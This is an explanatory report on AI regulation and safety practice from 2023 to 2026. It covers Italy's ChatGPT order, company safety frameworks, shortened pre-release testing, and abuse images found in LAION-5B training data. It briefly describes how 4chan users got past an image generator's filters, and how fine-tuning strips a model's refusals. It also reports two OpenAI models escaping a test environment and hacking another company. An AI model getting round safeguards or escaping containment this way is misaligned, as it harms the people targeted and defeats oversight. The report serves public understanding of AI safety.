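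The Garante applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and it requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. A company may rely on a person's consent, for example, on a contract with them, or on a "legitimate interest" of its own that it has weighed against their rights. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four findings in the emergency order of 30 March:

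- OpenAI did not inform people whose data it collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- OpenAI did not check ages, although its terms required users to be at least 13, and children could receive unsuitable answers.

The order required OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue. Altman replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, where about 1.8 million people had been using ChatGPT each month.

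The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures. The regulator offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI carried out the first seven by 30 April. Those seven covered notices, ways to object or have errors corrected, the legal basis for training, and an age gate. The other two were a plan, due by the end of May, for proper age verification and a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

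OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. New users had to enter a date of birth, and the service blocked anyone who gave an age under 13. Those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. Existing users only had to declare that they met the same conditions. A child could pass all of these checks by lying. That autumn OpenAI brought in Yoti, a company that checks ages from an identity document, a payment card or a selfie. Yoti's estimates from selfies were off by an average of 1.79 years, accurate enough to tell most adults from young children but not a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

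Correcting false statements proved harder. OpenAI told the Garante that it would correct errors where it could, and otherwise stop the model from giving out the personal information.

### What the order changed

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the ban, rather than the later fine, forced these changes. The ban did force some of them, but OpenAI had begun others earlier. The entries for the period before the order are based partly on what OpenAI told the Garante.

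| Change | Before 30 March 2023 | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | None at sign-up | Age gate by 28 April, Yoti checks later for users in Italy |
| Notice about training on web data | Nothing in the privacy policy for people who did not use ChatGPT | New notice, with links on the home and sign-up pages |
| Keeping chats out of training | On request from launch, online form from February | Switch in the settings for all users from 25 April |
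| Legal basis for training | Lawyers at work from 11 January, first draft on 24 February | OpenAI confirmed that it relied on legitimate interest |
| Irish subsidiary | Founded on 24 March | Irish regulator recognised it in February 2024 |

The age check meets all three tests for cause. OpenAI introduced it within a month of the order and presented it to the Garante as compliance. A commercial reason is hard to see, since the check added a step to signing up and could only turn users away. OpenAI later argued that no law required age verification and that it had complied voluntarily, but it was contesting a fine and had good reason to say so. Yoti's checks applied only in Italy, which also suggests that the Garante's order was the cause.

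The evidence that the ban led to the new privacy notice is nearly as strong. When OpenAI revised its privacy policy on 14 March, it left out people who had never used ChatGPT, but it added them within weeks of the ban. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI applied many of its changes across Europe, so the order's effect extended well beyond Italy.

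The order may only partly explain the chat-history switch. The timing fits, but OpenAI offered the switch worldwide and described it as an easier version of an existing opt-out. OpenAI announced it in *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, together with a planned subscription for businesses, the customers most worried about confidential data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly* presented it as a response to companies as well as government agencies. The order may have brought the switch forward by some weeks.

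OpenAI founded its Irish company six days before the ban and told the Garante that it had been preparing to do so before the leak. European law in general gave OpenAI a reason to set up the company, because a business with an EU base deals mainly with one national regulator rather than all of them. Cross-Border Data Forum therefore goes too far in attributing OpenAI's European presence to the regulators' investigations of 2023.

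### The fine and the appeal

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 revenue. €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks. Another €320,000 was for reporting the March leak to the Irish regulator but not to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million was for arranging a newspaper interview and advertisements for the publicity campaign without the Garante's prior agreement on their content, which the order required. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

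OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision on the first ground, jurisdiction, and did not examine the other nine. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of national regulators, a pending case moves to the regulator of the company's new home country if there is no final decision yet.

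The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, and that OpenAI's had ended before the Irish recognition. It had already sent Ireland the one complaint it considered unfinished, about false statements. The court disagreed because the guidance refers "mainly" to continuing infringements, which does not exclude completed ones. The court also reasoned that a regulator should not have to decide what kind of infringement occurred before establishing whether it has jurisdiction. Other national authorities had already handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

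After the court's reasons became public in May 2026, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) described the outcome as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement. The rule does let a company change its regulator during a case, but OpenAI's plans for Ireland predated this case.

The annulment did not clear OpenAI of the alleged infringements. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them up. When the court ruled, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's first four months.

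## Voluntary promises, company safety frameworks and shorter tests, 2023 to 2025

Italy's order against ChatGPT concerned personal data and children's access. Neither the order nor any American law specified how developers should test a model before releasing it. Instead, on 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. These were public promises that carried no legal penalty if broken.

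The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to red team major new models before release, using their own staff and independent experts. They would test whether a model could help people with biological, chemical or radiological weapons or with cyberattacks, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased. They would publish a report on each significant new model, with the results of the safety tests and the model's limitations. They also promised to guard unreleased weights, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to develop watermarks or other provenance information, which shows where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it.

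The commitments set no minimum length for the tests and no result that would stop a release. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that they also did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account. They applied only to models more powerful overall than the best ones then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. More companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September. For these companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model. This brought in firms that were behind the leaders, but it let a company release any number of models slightly weaker than its best one without testing or reporting on them.

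OpenAI had already red teamed DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 and published system cards for both, so the commitments mostly recorded what it already did. Their main effect came later, when journalists and researchers could compare the companies' behaviour with specific promises.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia went further. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Each company had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to assess its models against that threshold before deployment. If no safeguard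 could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

That last promise is much stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". Companies could also withhold commercially sensitive details.

The Seoul summit probably led some companies to write frameworks, since Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. The earliest frameworks came before the summit. Anthropic published in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, the French company Mistral was not among them, although it had signed in Seoul.

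### A duty to report, and its repeal

Between the two sets of promises, the United States briefly had a binding rule. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights, their red-teaming results and any steps they had taken in response. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication.

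The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at larger, future models. It required companies to report their red-team results, but they could then release a model even if the results were bad.

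President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that this ended the duty to submit test results and stopped the rules agencies were still drafting. Most of the order's other work was finished. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) that the agencies had already written their reports. Anyone could still use them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, had argued that such rules would hold American companies back while China advanced. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, expected companies to feel freer to put off safety measures.

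It is hard to tell how much the repeal reduced safety, because the public knows very little about what companies reported or what officials did with that information. A 2026 executive order contains some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it relies on voluntary oversight and does not require a licence.

### How a safety framework works

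OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example because OpenAI has revised it in public. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act and copy itself without human help. It defined low, medium, high and critical levels for each risk.

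Testers scored a model before and after adding safeguards. The first score measured the worst that someone might get out of the model, and the second measured what was left once refusals, classifiers and monitoring were in place. Under the rules in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the company could release a model only if its second score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

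Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, and they rate its risk as high. OpenAI adds a classifier that blocks such requests, and the testers try again. OpenAI can release the model if the rating falls to medium; otherwise it keeps the model in-house and continues working on it. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can delay a major release. All of these people belong to the company that wants to sell the model, although the board members are supposed to be more independent.

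OpenAI replaced this version on 15 April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | A model with high capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
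| Most dangerous level | Development stops unless safeguards bring the score down to high | Safeguards must also cover development |

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously stopped at medium. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old levels graded the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas the new ones grade what the model can do, and OpenAI separately judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under either version, OpenAI could have released a model that scored high before safeguards and medium after them. The new wording leaves more to judgement, however, because it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, notes that the new version did not yet specify what safeguards the critical level would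 require.

A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took the clause as proof that competition governs OpenAI's decisions. One argument for the clause is that holding back a model prevents little harm when an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer adopted the same clause, a release by the least careful one could allow all the others to lower their requirements.

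OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most harms that users and the press complained about in these years fall far below that threshold. A fake nude image of a schoolgirl or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot could not trigger the framework, however common such cases became. OpenAI handles them under other policies, which have no comparable rule for stopping a release.

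The framework has changed what OpenAI does. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, as having high capability in biology, and added safeguards before release although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. After two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026, experts told Fortune that the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model had critical cyber capability, the highest level in the framework.

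Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. When a model reaches a defined ability, Anthropic has to apply the next level's protections against misuse and theft. In the first version of the policy, it promised to pause training if those protections were not ready. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and includes tests for early signs that a model is approaching one, leaving time to prepare a response. Its first version was more tentative than the other two companies' frameworks about what that response would be. All three companies track biological and cyber risks,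 but they differ on persuasion. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's first big chance to apply its framework came with GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024. On 12 July, The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

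A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed the single week but considered it enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests had found anything alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already checked. The same person conceded that this was not the best way to do it, and said the team had agreed afterwards not to do it again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners. She said it had held back some audio and video features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

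The account is unusually well supported because the critics and the company agree on the main fact. Employees had expected the model to pass, and nothing has since suggested that GPT-4o could have helped anyone cause a catastrophe. They complained that setting the release date in advance left no time to act if the tests found something unexpected. GPT-4o did cause serious trouble a year later by flattering users, a problem the framework did not cover.

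Eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) had already written in its statement for the Seoul summit that it would need to allow more time for safety testing before major launches. It also reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the model.

### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. (GPT-4's system card gives eight months, but that also includes safety research and improvements to the model.) The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3, which reasons at length before it answers, and reports the sources' explanation that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google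 and xAI.

The Financial Times's sources had two more specific complaints. One was that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, meaning versions of the model that it went on to change before release. The other was that OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned models but had done so only with older, less capable ones. In such tests, testers train the model further on, say, virology papers to find out how much a determined group could get from it. These tests matter because the refusals that a developer trains into a model are easy to remove. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to remove them. A test of the finished product can therefore miss what the same model could do after someone steals its weights or a customer trains it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that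 the revised framework, published four days after the Financial Times report, no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, though he was still glad that OpenAI had updated it.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automated tests had sped up the work and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that no standard required fine-tuning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, that describing the testing as reduced was not very fair.

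Automation is a reasonable answer for some kinds of failure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations of a certain type. A team that tries 1,000 such conversations by hand has about a 10% chance of seeing one, whereas a program that runs 30,000 overnight has a 95% chance. But somebody must first think of that type of conversation. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests. A team with only a week would have missed them unless it worked much faster.

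Extra months of testing would not have settled whether a model was safe either. Spelda and Stritecky compare a language model with a large computer program, which has far too many possible paths for anyone to check them all. Red teaming only samples the model's behaviour, so predictions based on it can be wrong. They conclude that companies' safety claims rest largely on routines and announcements that make an uncertain product seem acceptable. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since tests before release have found many faults that developers then fixed. Still, the limits of sampling mean that the number of days spent testing is, on its own, a poor measure of how safe a model is.

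The Financial Times's sources attributed the shorter tests to competition, which fits the dates better than the repeal of the executive order does. OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's evaluations into a week while the order was still in force, and the order never set a minimum time for testing.

### Models without a safety report

In the spring of 2025, companies also released models before publishing the reports they had promised, or without publishing any. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, although it advertised the model as significantly better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions. It told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model.

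Whether this broke the promise to the White House depends on what "current" means in the July 2023 text. If it refers to the models available at the signing, the promise required a public report, because GPT-4.1 was much more capable than those models. If it refers to the best models available at the time of each new release, OpenAI did not have to publish one, because its own reasoning models were already more capable than GPT-4.1. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

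OpenAI also published other system cards after release. It published GPT-4o's card in August 2024, about three months after the launch. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025, and published the card on 25 February. OpenAI kept its promise to publish the card before widening access, but by then paying customers had spent three weeks using the tool, which OpenAI described in the card as a frontier model.

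In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Many people then considered it the most capable model available. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already red teamed the model, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short one in mid-April. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's, had examined the model.

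A company may have run its tests without publishing a report, but outsiders then can't notice a gap in them before the public starts using the model. A report published weeks later is too late to influence the decision to release.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was the only risk in OpenAI's first framework that dealt with the old fear of deception in elections. It was also the only one of the four categories in which GPT-4o scored above low in OpenAI's tests, and the model's text only just reached medium. GPT-4o's political text was no more persuasive overall than text written by people, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

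OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, removed persuasion from the framework. The company said it would instead address the risk through its written rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release. The revised framework covers harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Persuasion fits those criteria badly because propaganda usually works slowly and existed long before AI.

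One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was reasonable, because persuasion is vaguer than help with a weapon and hard to measure before release. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be a grave danger to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects fake political media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a detailed critique of the revision, noted that the first version had defined the critical level as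 a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It argued that society could not cope with such a model even with advance warning and preparation, so OpenAI should track the risk long before it becomes a problem.

That last argument is the strongest, because a framework exists to catch abilities that models don't yet have. OpenAI's commercial interest is harder to assess. A risk already rated medium might well have blocked a later, more persuasive model, but no published document shows that this influenced the decision.

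*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people can easily say they have changed their minds, but giving money costs them something.

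Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could shift its users' views without telling them it was trying to. In an experiment with 3,160 people, the chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade. One reason for the gap may be that the policy seldom comes up in everyday use, such as asking for recipes or help with work.

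These results weaken the argument that nobody can test persuasion before release. An effect of 21 points from one conversation is large enough to measure in a short trial, which a developer could repeat with each new model. The results also suggest that a covertly biased assistant, at least on a single policy over two months, is less of a threat than a chatbot that somebody openly uses to persuade a voter or a donor. OpenAI's ban on campaign use covers the second case, but OpenAI can enforce it only if it notices the campaign.

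European rules have since brought the subject back. In early 2025, a draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act made tests for disinformation optional, which some Members of the European Parliament criticised. The final code, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI signed the code, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the code and a new Californian law. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach.

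### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most direct check on the 2023 promises. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed marking scheme and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

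Those zeros may not mean that the weights were unprotected, because a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about how would also score zero. Similarly, OpenAI's first place shows that it disclosed more than the others. Its score is compatible with a week of tests for GPT-4o, because the commitments didn't set a length for testing.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on 100 questions about how they build and release their models. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though changes to the questions between the two editions may explain part of the fall. The marking is strict about vague answers. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, OpenAI scored zero on how it acquires training data because it gave only a general sentence about public information, partners and users.

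The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and several companies received a D. The institute campaigns for much stricter rules, and the grades depend heavily on what the panel thinks a company ought to be doing, so the ranking of the companies is probably more informative than the grades.

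### Testing as the last step

All of these scores rely on what companies publish. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) instead interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. They worked at technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the system, and four described cases in which it began just before release.

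By that stage, a serious flaw is expensive to fix. One tester recalled that, on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found that they could break into a weather forecasting system, switch off sensors and invent disasters. The fake disasters amused the managers at first, and they considered using them for publicity. When the managers learned that the flaw was in the basic design and that the defenders could not repair it, they ordered the attacks to stop.

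Other testers had little chance to discover anything unexpected. One received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. Such a company may test more when the rules tighten, but only enough to stay more compliant than a competitor.

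Testers were often junior and outnumbered. One government project had six testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team had four part-time interns. When asked whom they were protecting, testers gave vague or conflicting answers, and few had research about real users to draw on.

The study covered only 17 people, whom the researchers found through social networks and personal referrals, so it cannot show how common any of this is. More than half had less than a year's experience. The leading American laboratories have larger teams and bring in outside experts, and OpenAI begins its tests on early versions of a model. Yet the GPT-4o episode followed a similar pattern, with a fixed launch date, a short test at the end and little time to act on bad results. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming while the design can still change and including the people most likely to be harmed.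 They add that testers who already spend their days looking at violent and sexual material would need more support to take on the extra work.

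## Sexual images, election fakes and the first Sora, 2023 to 2024

Developers choose and filter an image generator's training pictures long before any red teaming. In December 2023 a study showed that the best-known public collection of such pictures contained child sexual abuse material.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by the German AI research non-profit LAION, contains more than 5.85 billion entries from the public web. Each entry pairs a caption with the web address of a picture, which developers download separately. Parts of the dataset were used to train Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) tried to measure how much child sexual abuse material the addresses led to. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, told Fortune (2023)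 that he began in September after a tip from someone whose colleague had noticed suspicious keywords in the captions.

The team searched the collection without looking at the images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from a picture, for images they have already identified as abuse. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because altering a single pixel changes it completely. Resizing a picture has little effect on a perceptual hash, such as the one Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces. Thiel compared the collection with these lists, then used classifiers and a search for similar pictures to find candidates that were on no list. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Some of the material had come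 from mainstream social media.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The suspected images were a tiny share of the collection. According to Fortune, researchers had believed until then that image generators produced such pictures only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. Thiel thought the abuse images probably added to this ability, though not necessarily by much. He was more worried about images that appeared repeatedly, because repetition strengthens what a model learns about particular victims.

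LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, a day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) pointed out that it had built filters against illegal content before releasing the data. As early as 2021, its leaders had discussed in public chats that the data might contain abuse material, so they knew of the risk and relied on filters that turned out to be too weak.

In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version. It had compared its data with about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. LAION (2024) called that number an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead, and said larger estimates were wrong. But the limit applies only to material that somebody had already identified. To reduce the amount of unidentified material, LAION also removed all of the roughly 65 million entries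 that combined a suspicious caption with a very high score from a classifier for unsafe images.

LAION complained that it first heard of the study from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because computer security researchers normally warn the maker of a faulty product before going to the press. However, Thiel's team had reported the links to child-protection organisations, which can urge websites to delete the pictures themselves.

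Nobody could remove the influence of the abuse images from models that developers had already trained. Runway took an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion off the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the study, but many people had copies by then. The company described the removal as the planned retirement of an old model and did not mention the abuse images.

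### The principles signed with Thorn

In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, signed a set of child-safety principles. Thorn, a non-profit that makes tools for detecting abuse material, had written them with the organisation All Tech Is Human and some of the companies. The signatories promised to remove abuse material from their training data and report confirmed cases, to test throughout development whether a model could produce it, and to publish their progress (Thorn, 2024). They also promised to address the risk of training one model on both depictions of children and adult sexual content. 404 Media was sceptical, noting in *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* that the collaboration so far amounted to a white paper. Like the promises to the White House, the principles carried no penalty for companies that broke them.

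Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected the companies' own accounts of their first year. Thorn did not audit them.

| Company | Training data | Tests of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matching and classifiers at several stages | More than 19,000 hostile prompts written, more than 700,000 responses evaluated in 2024 |
| Meta | Filters all research data except data that people have fully reviewed or that comes from platforms with their own checks | Red teaming as far as the law allows |
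| Mistral AI | Filters all data for nudity | Automated tests, with more red teaming planned |
| Anthropic | Was still setting up hash matching | Tests all released models |
| OpenAI | "Takes steps" to remove abuse material, no figures | Red teaming and other tests, no figures |

Mistral reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets, but a nudity filter is a poor substitute for a specialised one. Portnoff and Simpson note that abuse images often have low production value and that exploitative pictures of children may show no nudity. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) also concluded that more companies needed a plan for models that combine innocent pictures of children with adult content. In October 2024, two smaller signatories, the film-effects company Metaphysic and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, told Thorn that they had made no progress since July because of other priorities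 (Thorn, 2025).

The law makes it hard to measure how well safeguards against child sexual abuse material work. Meta noted that creating such material is a federal crime in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Developers therefore cannot generate a large set of these images and count how many their checks catch, as OpenAI did with violent or hateful pictures. Researchers have to use harmless stand-ins. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing all pictures of children from the training data would prevent a model from generating abuse material, using a child wearing glasses as the stand-in. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection the size of LAION-5B. The filtered models could still be made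 to draw a child wearing glasses, though this took more effort and the child usually looked older. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues concluded that such filtering gives limited protection to a model on a company's servers and none to one whose weights anybody can download and retrain.

Public counts of AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material can be misleading. In 2025 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects these reports for American police, received more than a million, compared with 67,000 the year before. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report, revealed that most of them came from Amazon, which had scanned its training data against lists of known images. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated pictures. The company had deliberately set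 a low threshold for a match and expected many false alarms. It also could not tell the centre where the pictures came from, which made the reports unusable. Other developers sent only a handful of reports, but with enough detail for an investigation.

OpenAI filtered sexual content for DALL·E 2 in 2022, before both the LAION study and the principles. Searching specifically for abuse material seems to have become common later. In January 2026, a data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that there had been a big shift over the previous year in the number of companies asking for help with cleaning their data. The study probably contributed to this, because possessing such images was already a crime and, after December 2023, developers that collected pictures from the web could not plausibly say they had not expected to find any.

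### The fake images of Taylor Swift

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. One post reportedly had 47 million views before X removed it, and the site blocked searches for her name for two days. Graphika, a company that studies social networks, traced the images to a game on the message board 4chan in which users competed to get past the filters of commercial image generators, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. The users targeted at least one other public figure more often than Swift.

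The users favoured Microsoft Designer, a free tool built on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. It already refused plainly sexual requests, but users got around this by disguising celebrities' names and describing sexual scenes without sexual words. Within about a week, 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Microsoft had changed the tool, and VentureBeat noted that the known tricks had stopped working. According to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, Microsoft said it had strengthened its existing safety systems, although its investigation could not confirm that the images on X were made with Designer. OpenAI said they were not made with ChatGPT or its service for developers.

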